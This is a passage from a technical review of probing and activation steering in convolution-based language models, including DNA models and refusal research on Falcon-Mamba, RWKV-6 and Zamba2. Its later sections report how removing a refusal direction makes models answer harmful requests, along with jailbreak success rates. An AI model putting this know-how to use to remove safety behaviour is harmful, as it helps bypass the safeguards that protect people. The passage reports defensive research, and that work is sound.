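If all the copies are perpendicular and equally long, the two vectors share only the middle term and have a cosine similarity of 1/3. Two of the wrong orders score just as high. In 80% of examples, the list also contains the query's own order, which scores 1. A model that picks the most similar vector will usually choose the wrong entry.

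Mamba2 could in principle avoid this failure. It has separate taps for the vectors that write to memory and those that read from it, so it could use $w_0, w_1, w_2$ for writing and $w_2, w_1, w_0$ for reading, with zero at lag 3. If the projections were also the same, the reading vector at the end of the query would exactly match the writing vector at the answer. The failure therefore probably comes from training rather than from a limit on what the architecture can represent.

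A modified Mamba with a path that bypasses the convolution and leads into the scan did well on this task, and among two-layer models it beat the transformer. But the team also added position embeddings, which they say played a significant role, so we can't tell from this result how much the new path helped by itself. They caution that larger models and hybrids may behave differently.

The convolved vector encodes token order, so one probe can learn to detect "4 is the current token" and another "4 was the previous token". A probe for "4 is one of the last two tokens" has to combine the directions those two probes learn, and it may work badly if most of its training examples have the 4 in the same position.

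### What earlier positions learn to hold

The features at a position also depend on what training rewards. The third version of Allen-Zhu's paper on Canon layers added an explanation of why these layers speed up learning on tasks with many steps.

Suppose we train a network to follow three links in a list, then freeze it and train new layers on top to follow a fourth. According to Allen-Zhu, this fails completely. The frozen network wasn't trained to keep details that three links don't require, such as which value the question asked about or whether a token belongs to the question or the answer. If all the layers train together, the errors on four-link questions also change the lower layers, which then learn to keep those details. Allen-Zhu calls this backward feature correction.

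In a language model, the missing detail may have to be at an earlier token as well as in a lower layer. Attention can carry the training signal back to that token, but only after the model has learned where to attend. A convolution provides a short route from the beginning. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the convolution's output at position $t$, the gradient with respect to its input is

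$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} = \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot g_{t+j}$$

plus $g_t$ if there is a residual link. The vector at $t$ therefore receives training signal directly from the next three positions. Over several layers, the signal can move down and back at the same time, which Allen-Zhu describes as travelling diagonally.

If this is right, a feature at one token may be there mainly because the model uses it at the next few tokens. Such a feature could be hard to explain from the token it appears on or from the prediction made there. The same can happen in a plain transformer through attention, so we would have to compare the two to find out whether Canon layers produce more such features.

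Allen-Zhu's learning curves and first-block experiments fit this explanation, but they don't show which features appear at which positions. Generally easier optimisation, for example, could also produce similar curves.

### Features along a DNA sequence

DNA is better suited than ordinary text to measuring where a feature begins and ends, because biologists have marked the start and end of many genes, binding sites and other elements to the exact base (the letters A, C, G and T).

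The largest example with Hyena-type convolutions is Evo 2, which was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). The *Evo 2* code page lists its architecture as StripedHyena 2 and its maximum context as one million base pairs. Each base is a single token (*Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints*), so each position in the model corresponds to one position in the DNA.

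Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes training SAEs on layer 26 of the model, in collaboration with the Arc Institute, which developed Evo 2. One of the SAEs is public as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*. The features correspond to biological elements including prophages (viral DNA inside a bacterial genome) and the boundaries between exons (the parts of a gene that cells keep in its RNA copy) and introns (the parts they cut out).

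Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* ranks features by how well they identify known elements, and many have very high F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a feature's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of the element that the feature finds). *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Evo 2's SAE features were more interpretable than its raw activations in 42 of 55 tests on human genome annotations.

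The prophage feature worked less well when tested on other genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, reports that the feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. After a clustering step, the feature's average Matthews correlation coefficient (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2.

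None of these scores measures a feature's width in positions. They could hardly detect a smear of a few bases in a long element anyway. Suppose a feature marks an element perfectly, except that it is either three bases late or continues for three bases too long:

| Length of the element | F1 if the feature is three bases late | F1 if it continues three bases too long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 base | 0 | 0.40 |
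| 10 bases | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 40,000 bases | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

A prophage can be tens of thousands of bases long, so a feature that stayed active slightly past its end would have almost the same F1 score. Protein-binding sites in DNA are much shorter, so they would be a better test. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) used them to evaluate features from the third layer of HyenaDNA, a smaller Hyena model. The researchers labelled every base of human chromosome 14 as inside or outside a known binding site, and counted a feature as active if it exceeded 0.15. A feature would lose precision if it stayed active past the end of a site, but also if it responded to similar sequences elsewhere.

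Averaging a feature's activation at each distance from an element's edge would be more informative. But the feature could start late even without a convolution, because Evo 2 processes DNA in one direction and may need several bases to recognise an element. Activation that continues after the element ends is better evidence of spreading, but Hyena's long filters could also cause it.

These features may also be useful for steering. Arc Institute says its SAE can control features to generate specific DNA sequences. That statement doesn't include a success rate or specify which positions were edited, so it is little evidence of whether a single-position edit would work.

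### A probe at each offset

The most direct way to measure how far a concept spreads is to train a separate probe at each offset from its token. The prompts either contain or lack the concept at a known position $t$, with the following words held fixed. Each probe classifies the prompts as containing or lacking the concept, using only the vectors at its own position ($t$, $t+1$, and so on).

It is important to train a new probe at every offset. In the two-channel example, the convolution's copies at $t$, $t+1$ and $t+2$ were $(6,\ 4)$, $(3,\ -4)$ and $(0,\ 2)$. Suppose the surrounding words add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each channel, and half the prompts contain the concept. The best possible linear probes would then have these accuracies:

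| Offset | Probe trained at $t$ and reused | New probe at each offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The reused probe would suggest that the concept stays at a single position, but the new probes detect it almost as easily one token later. Accuracy alone also exaggerates the size of the later copies. The copy at $t+1$ is about 30% shorter than the one at $t$, but both are so far above the noise that their accuracies are nearly the same. Researchers should therefore also report the distance between the average activations for the two sets of prompts.

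A probe at $t-1$ is an easy control to add. It should perform at chance, because in these models no position receives information from later tokens. If it does better, the earlier words predict the concept. The words after $t$ also need checking. If "Curie" follows "Marie" in most of the prompts, a probe at $t+1$ can succeed by detecting "Curie", even if no information has moved from $t$ to $t+1$.

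It is harder to separate the convolution's effect from those of attention and the scan, which also carry content to later tokens. The best comparison is a model trained in the same way without the convolution. Allen-Zhu's paired transformers come close, although the Canon models also use less rotary position encoding. If a concept were detectable for three tokens in the Canon model but only one in the plain model, the Canon layers would be a likely cause, but we couldn't attribute the spread to them if it were detectable for three tokens in both. Removing the convolution's taps on earlier tokens from a trained model is quicker, but later layers have learned to rely on them, so the removal could also change the results by disrupting those layers.

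None of the results described so far for LFM2 and Canon models measures how many token positions a concept spans. For a Canon model, one could start by probing the output of Canon-A in the first layer, before attention has moved information between positions. At that point, information about a token can reach only its own position and the next three. A probe for the token's identity should fall to chance at the fourth position after it, and the probe's accuracy at each earlier position would show how much information about the token each tap passes on. Probes for more abstract concepts, such as harmful intent, would have to read later layers, where a comparison with a plain transformer becomes necessary.

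## Steering behaviour and refusal in models with short convolutions

Steering with a direction can control the behaviour of several models with short convolutions, in some cases about as well as in transformers. Most of the experiments apply the edit at every token while the model writes its reply, and few test whether editing one position would be enough.

### Contrastive steering in Mamba and RWKV

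Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran an early steering test in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*. They used contrastive activation addition, which computes a steering vector from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows a given behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the answer letter. The pairs covered seven behaviours, including hallucination, refusal, survival instinct and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

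This estimate uses a single position and is fairly clean, because the two prompts are identical up to the answer letter. The convolution brings the same copies of the preceding tokens to the letter's position in both prompts, so only the letter can cause a difference. The estimate leaves out the rotated copies of the letter at the next three positions.

Paulo and colleagues made a much broader edit, adding the steering vector at all token positions during generation. They compared Mamba-2.8b with BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text, after fine-tuning both for chat. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). Sycophancy hardly changed in either. They also compared RWKV-v5 7B with Llama-2-7b-chat. Steering had smaller but steadier effects in RWKV on some behaviours, including refusal. In Llama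 2, stronger steering sometimes had a weaker effect.

These differences don't show that Mamba is harder to steer. Paulo and colleagues reported the best layer for each strength and didn't normalise the vectors, so the same multiplier could push one model much harder than another. They name the convolution as one of the two ways Mamba moves information between positions, but they didn't test it separately from the scan.

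They also tried steering the recurrent state, using the difference between average states instead of between average activations. This changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the activations together usually worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. They attribute this to activation steering already changing the state.

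In one demonstration, researchers added a state vector to RWKV-v5 only once, at the last token before the reply. The vector was the difference between the model's state after an instruction to use French and its state after an instruction to write in English. When asked in English for a story about dogs, the model wrote one in French.

This single-position edit has a lasting effect, but it differs from editing a concept at one token because the state summarises all the tokens so far and the edit bypasses the token shift that feeds it. The edit also doesn't need to stay in the state for long. If a channel keeps 90% of its content at each step, 35% of the edit remains after ten tokens and 0.5% after fifty, but by then the French words already in the story make the model more likely to continue in French.

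### Amplifying activations in the scan

Mohan and colleagues, whose average gain of 8.27% was mentioned earlier, multiply activations instead of adding a direction. They first look for a layer where a measure of how information spreads across the parameters suddenly rises, which is layer 20 of 24 in Mamba-130M. Within that layer's scan, they select the components that vary most across texts. They then set each of these components to zero in turn and measure how much the model's next-word predictions worsen.

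Of the 668 selected components in Mamba-130M, 435 lowered accuracy by at least 2% when removed, and the team multiplied these by 5. Another 155 made little difference and were multiplied by 2. The edit therefore amplifies 590 of 768 components, or about 77%. The team chose the factors on general text and used them unchanged on benchmarks of question answering, instruction following and long-text retrieval. The models tested include Mamba-2 and Hyena.

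The method doesn't involve choosing a token position, so the scaling presumably applies at all of them. The scaling also comes after the convolution. If we ignore SiLU, the scan's input in channel $i$ is $\sum_j w_{j,i}\,u_{t-j,i}$, and multiplying what the scan computes from it by 5 amplifies the content from all four tokens in that channel equally. We therefore can't tell from a benchmark gain which position holds a concept.

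The size of the gain is also uncertain. For Mamba-130M, the paper reports an average improvement of 23.32% but a largest improvement of 17.5%, which can't both be on the same scale. The 17.5% is for IFEval, a test of following instructions, but a separate table lists the same IFEval accuracy, 72.5%, with and without steering at layer 20. The choice of layer does matter in that table, where steering any of the four nearest layers lowered accuracy to between 59% and 69%.

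### Where harm is readable in Falcon-Mamba

Bosco and Srinivasan studied refusal in much more detail. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, which they compared with two transformers (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), RWKV-6, and Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of Mamba2 and attention.

They first trained linear probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones at several places in Falcon-Mamba's blocks. They tested the probes on prompts matched for length and sentence structure so that the probes couldn't rely on wording. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance).

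| Place in the block | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Step size $\Delta$ | 0.95 |
| Input vector $B$ | 0.79 |
| Reading vector $C$ | 0.78 |
| Block output | 0.99 |

A probe that used only surface features scored 0.54. The step size controls how strongly each token updates the recurrent state, through $\bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ and $\bar{B}_t = \Delta_t B_t$. A larger step erases more of the state's old content and adds more of the current token. Probes at the step size also detected harm in five base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, scoring 0.89 to 0.99.

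However, the model doesn't seem to need the harm signal in the step size to refuse. When Bosco and Srinivasan replaced the step size with a constant, the probe at the block output still worked perfectly on their less strictly matched prompts, so information about harm also reaches the block output by other routes. In a small test of 24 replies, the model refused 95.8% of harmful requests, compared with 91.7% before the change.

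### Averaging over the prompt hides the position

Mamba computes $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ from the convolved vector, so each can depend on content from up to four tokens. The probes can't show which token the content came from, because they use the average activation over up to 128 prompt tokens.

The paper's refusal direction is a difference-in-means vector computed from the same pooled activations, whereas Arditi and colleagues used activations at a single token.

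We can see what averaging does from the convolution formula. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, and apart from small differences at the end of the prompt,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t h'_t \;\approx\; \Big(\sum_j w_j\Big) \odot \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t$$

An average over the prompt depends only on the sum of the taps, not their order. In the earlier examples, one set of taps kept the concept $(6,\ 8)$ at its own position and another shifted it to the next. The copies add up to $(6.6,\ 8.0)$ in the first case and $(6.0,\ 8.8)$ in the second. These vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.99, so the average points in nearly the same direction whether the concept stays or shifts.

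A direction estimated at the wrong token may miss a concept that the convolution has shifted to another position. Averaging over all the prompt's tokens avoids this problem, as long as the concept stays within the prompt. However, copies of the concept at different positions can partly cancel, and a concept that occurs at only one token contributes less to the average as the prompt gets longer.

### Mapping refusal from one model into another

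Bosco and Srinivasan also wanted to know whether transformers and state-space models represent refusal in the same way. They ran two models on the same prompts and looked for the rotation that best aligned their activations:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\mathsf T}R = I} \lVert R X_s - X_t \rVert_F$$

Here the columns of $X_s$ and $X_t$ are the source and target models' activations for each prompt. The condition $R^{\mathsf T}R = I$ preserves all lengths and angles, so concepts that are perpendicular in Llama remain perpendicular when rotated into Falcon-Mamba's space. A more flexible map could stretch the space until almost any direction pointed towards refusal. In the paper's tests of such a map, even a random direction could reach a cosine similarity of 0.515 with the target's refusal direction.

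A harm probe trained on Llama worked almost perfectly in Falcon-Mamba after the rotation. A harder test left out one category of prompts at a time when fitting both the rotation and the probe. The rotated probe and Falcon-Mamba's own probe both averaged 0.95 on the left-out categories, and both scored low on the same ones. On prompts about discrimination, the hardest category, Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 and the rotated one 0.75.

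To test whether the direction also controls behaviour, Bosco and Srinivasan rotated Llama's refusal direction into each of the other architectures and removed it there. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered.

| Model and place of the edit | Unedited | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
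| RWKV-6, output of the token-mixing block | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Zamba2, Mamba2 output | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

The result is clearest for Falcon-Mamba and the Mamba2 blocks in Zamba2. In RWKV-6, removing a random direction also had a large effect according to the automated judge, but human raters found a harmful answer in only one of 17 such replies. The team had to choose a strength for the edit in at least RWKV-6 and Zamba2, so "removal" in those models is closer to steering away from refusal than to strict directional ablation.

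The experiment shows that the direction matters for refusal in these models, but it is weaker evidence that all of them share one representation. Before fitting the rotation, the team standardised both models' activations, rescaling each dimension separately, so the full map is less rigid than a pure rotation. Without standardisation, the rotated direction from Llama had a cosine similarity of only 0.68 to Falcon-Mamba's own direction, and removing it barely changed Falcon-Mamba's behaviour.

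With standardisation, the similarity between the rotated direction and Falcon-Mamba's own direction was 0.998, so removing either should have about the same effect. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction led the model to answer 41.5% of the requests.

This match may also be too easy to find. The paired prompts include harmful and harmless ones, and the difference between the two groups is probably one of the largest patterns in both models' activations. A rotation that aligns the activations will tend to align that difference too. Mismatching the prompts made the rotated probe fail, as one would expect if the representations are shared. But this also scrambled the difference between the groups, unless the prompts were mismatched only within each group. The test with missing categories is stronger, because the two probes agreed on the difficulty of prompts that neither the probes nor the rotation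 had been fitted to.

Reusing a direction from another model could also improve the detection of harmful prompts. With 64 labelled prompts from Falcon-Mamba and a direction from Llama, the detector caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in categories outside the labelled set, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 62.8% for a direction estimated from the same 64 prompts alone.

### Block output or residual stream

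Bosco and Srinivasan's main practical recommendation is to estimate the refusal direction at the block output, before the block adds that output to the residual stream. They tested this by steering towards refusal on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A detector checked each prompt once, and if it classified the prompt as harmful, the system added the refusal direction throughout the reply.

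Without steering, about 98% of these jailbreaks succeeded on both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral. With steering of the same absolute strength, the success rates were:

| Direction estimated at | Direction added at | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block output | Block output | 6% | 15% |
| Block output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

For Mistral, "block output" means the attention output. Falcon-Mamba's text mostly broke down into repetition, which the automated judge counted as compliance, so its 100% doesn't mean that it gave harmful answers to every prompt.

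The first two Falcon-Mamba results are equal for a simple reason. If $x_t$ is the residual vector, $o_t$ the block output and $u$ the refusal direction, then

$$x_t + (o_t + \alpha u) = (x_t + o_t) + \alpha u$$

A Mamba block adds nothing else to the residual stream, so the two edits are the same. Comparing directions estimated at different places is more informative.

The direction that Arditi and colleagues estimated in the residual stream controlled refusal in 13 transformers, so the stream can't be unsuitable in general. Other differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Arditi and colleagues used a single token, tested candidates from many layers for their effect on refusal, and steered at only one layer. Bosco and Srinivasan averaged over the prompt and steered at several layers at once, eight in Falcon-Mamba.

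The residual stream carries earlier content forward, so its refusal directions at different layers may be very similar. With strength $\alpha$ at each of the eight layers, identical directions from the stream would give a total push of $8\alpha$, while perpendicular directions from the block outputs would give only $\sqrt{8}\,\alpha$, or about $2.8\alpha$. Steering at several layers could therefore push much harder with directions from the stream, and this alone might make the text break down. Repeating the comparison at one layer or matching the total push could test this.

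Results at lower strengths also suggest that the original comparison was too harsh on the residual stream. In tests with 40 prompts per setting, the jailbreaks' success rate fell as follows without any loss of coherence:

| Model | Unsteered | Best with direction from the residual stream | Best with direction from the block output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 100% | 82.5% | 70% |
| Mistral | 100% | 92.5% | 60% |
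| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5% | 7.5% | 20% |

The block output was the better source for Falcon-Mamba and Mistral, but the residual stream was better for Llama. With samples this small, the Llama result could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the earlier success of residual-stream directions in transformers. The block output is a reasonable first choice for a Mamba model, though it is still unclear whether it is better in general.

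RWKV-6 provides the strongest evidence against steering in the residual stream. Adding a refusal direction there, at four times the length of the typical residual vector, left the jailbreak success rate at 47.5%. A much smaller push in the refusal direction at the token-mixing block's output lowered the rate to 17.5%. A random push of the same size at that output raised it to 82.5%, so the output is sensitive to almost any disturbance, but only the refusal direction made the model safer.

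### Mamba2 and attention in Zamba2

Zamba2-7B has 81 layers, 13 of which include attention. Because the model uses both Mamba2 and attention to mix tokens, Bosco and Srinivasan could directly compare how much each contributes to refusal. Removing the refusal direction from the Mamba2 outputs made the model answer 93.3% of harmful requests, compared with 16.7% when they removed it from the attention outputs. The latter effect was small enough that it could be due to chance.

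They suggest this happens because the refusal signal accumulates over many Mamba2 blocks. Relative to the other activations, the signal was about as strong in a typical Mamba2 block (0.37) as in an attention block (0.28). But there are 68 Mamba2 and only 13 attention blocks, so the signals add up to about 25 for Mamba2 and 3.6 for attention.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team tested several removal strengths for Mamba2 but only one for attention, and they had chosen that one for adding the direction. A better-chosen strength might have shown a larger role for attention. Adding the refusal direction worked at least as well with attention as with Mamba2. Steering attention lowered the jailbreaks' success rate from 31.7% to zero, compared with 5% when steering the Mamba2 outputs.

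Detecting harmful requests from the Mamba2 outputs was also less reliable than steering the model at those outputs. The detector flagged every harmless request written in the style of a jailbreak, even after the team trained it on such examples. The same training solved the problem at the attention outputs.

Each Mamba2 output combines the effects of the convolution, the recurrent state and the gate, so the large effect of steering it could come from any of them. Steering also worked less well in the smaller Zamba2-2.7B. Steering that model's Mamba2 outputs lowered the jailbreak success rate only from 98.3% to 81.7%, and no strength the team tried at the attention outputs both prevented jailbreaks and kept the text coherent.

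### Steering for the whole reply

In the jailbreak experiments, both the estimate and the edit cover more than one position, and an edit strength that works for the whole reply may not work at a single token.

The detector prevents this broad edit from affecting ordinary prompts. When Bosco and Srinivasan left steering on for every prompt, Falcon-Mamba refused 86% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, up from 12% without steering. With the detector, the rate stayed at 12%. However, returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires works as well as a defence, so the experiment is mainly useful as evidence that the direction controls refusal.

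The main tests stopped after 64 tokens. When the team extended the replies to 256 tokens, the steering strength that had worked before left only about one reply in ten coherent. No other strength they tried both prevented the jailbreak and kept the text readable, possibly because the effects of steering build up as the direction is added at each token. Steering only at the end of the prompt or for the first few tokens might do less damage, but it might also let the model return to the harmful request.

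### What the skip term shows

Bosco and Srinivasan considered whether a good refusal direction has to come from a part of the model that mixes tokens. In the two transformers, a direction from the MLP output worked about as well as one from attention, or better. For Falcon-Mamba, they used the scan's skip term, which is the second part of

$$y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

In the paper's notation, $h_t$ is the recurrent state and $x_t$ is the scan's input. Steering with a direction from the skip term $D x_t$ lowered the jailbreaks' success rate from 100% to 17.5%, although the model also refused harmless requests more often. The paper concludes that mixing isn't necessary, because the skip term carries no information between tokens.

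That is true of the recurrent state but not of the convolution. The scan's input has already passed through the convolution and SiLU, so the skip term is

$$D x_t = D \odot \mathrm{SiLU}\Big(b + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot u_{t-j}\Big)$$

The skip term can contain content from the current token and the three before it. The experiment shows that a useful refusal direction doesn't have to come from the recurrent part of the scan's output. It doesn't show that the convolution is unnecessary, because both the skip term and the block output include it.

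The MLP test in transformers is cleaner because Llama and Mistral have no short convolutions and their MLPs process each position separately. But attention has already added content from other tokens to the residual stream from which the MLP gets its input, so the test shows only that one can estimate the direction from a component that doesn't itself mix content across tokens.

The skip term is one of the terms summed to give $y_t$, so adding a vector to it is the same as adding the vector to $y_t$. Steering the skip term therefore tests a direction estimated from that term, not whether the model normally uses the term for refusal.

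The team also steered the raw input to the block, apparently before the convolution, but this worked badly as a defence. At one steering strength, the model refused every harmless prompt in the test while 57.5% of the jailbreaks still succeeded, and stronger steering garbled the text. An edit at this point also changes the gate and, when applied at every token, sends overlapping copies through the convolution. This is evidence against steering the block's input at all positions, but it doesn't show how an edit at one position would work.

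One could isolate the convolution's effect by estimating two directions at the same token, one from $u_t$ just before the convolution and one from the convolved vector just after it. Steering with each direction and then changing one tap at a time would show whether the copies from neighbouring tokens matter for refusal.

### Architectures with and without steering tests

The table combines these studies with the earlier experiments on names and stored pairs.

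| Architecture | What researchers have tested | Edit at a single position |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Steering of several behaviours, including refusal, in models of 2.8 and 7 billion parameters | Only for names, in Mamba-370M |
| Mamba2 | Scaling of activations; an attempt to steer refusal in Codestral-Mamba-7B | No |
| Hyena | Scaling of activations | No |
| RWKV, which has token shift | Steering of several behaviours, including refusal, in 7-billion-parameter models | Only of the recurrent state |
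| Zamba2 hybrid | Steering of refusal at the Mamba2 and attention outputs | No |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrids | Patching of recalled pairs, but no steering in these studies | Yes, with patching |
| LFM2 and transformers with Canon layers | No steering in these studies | No |

The negative result for Codestral-Mamba probably reflects its training more than the Mamba2 architecture. It is a code model that rarely refuses harmful requests. Probes detected harm almost perfectly, but adding the refusal direction never produced refusals in coherent text. Steering refusal works only if the model has learned to refuse, so a fair test of Mamba2 would need a model with thorough safety training. The Zamba2 results suggest that steering could work in such a model.

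The clearest success with a single-position edit is still the name-swapping experiment in Mamba-370M. Names occur at known tokens, but a model may have to combine information from a whole sentence to recognise a harmful request, so refusal could depend on several positions.

The gates around the convolution in LFM2 could make the same steering strength work in one sentence and fail in another. Allen-Zhu's public Canon models have no chat training, so one could steer them towards a language or a topic instead of refusal.

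Qwen3.5-9B would be a natural choice of Gated DeltaNet model, since patching at the last token alone could redirect its answers. However, adding a single direction is a much smaller change than replacing whole vectors.

Falcon-Mamba would be the easiest model for testing whether refusal can be steered from a single position, since an edit over the whole reply already works. One could add the direction only at the last prompt token, before the convolution in one run and after it in another, using a direction estimated at each place. If only the edit before the convolution produced refusals, the copies at the following positions would probably be important. If neither edit did, changing a single position might be too weak, and one would have to extend the edit token by token to find how many are needed.
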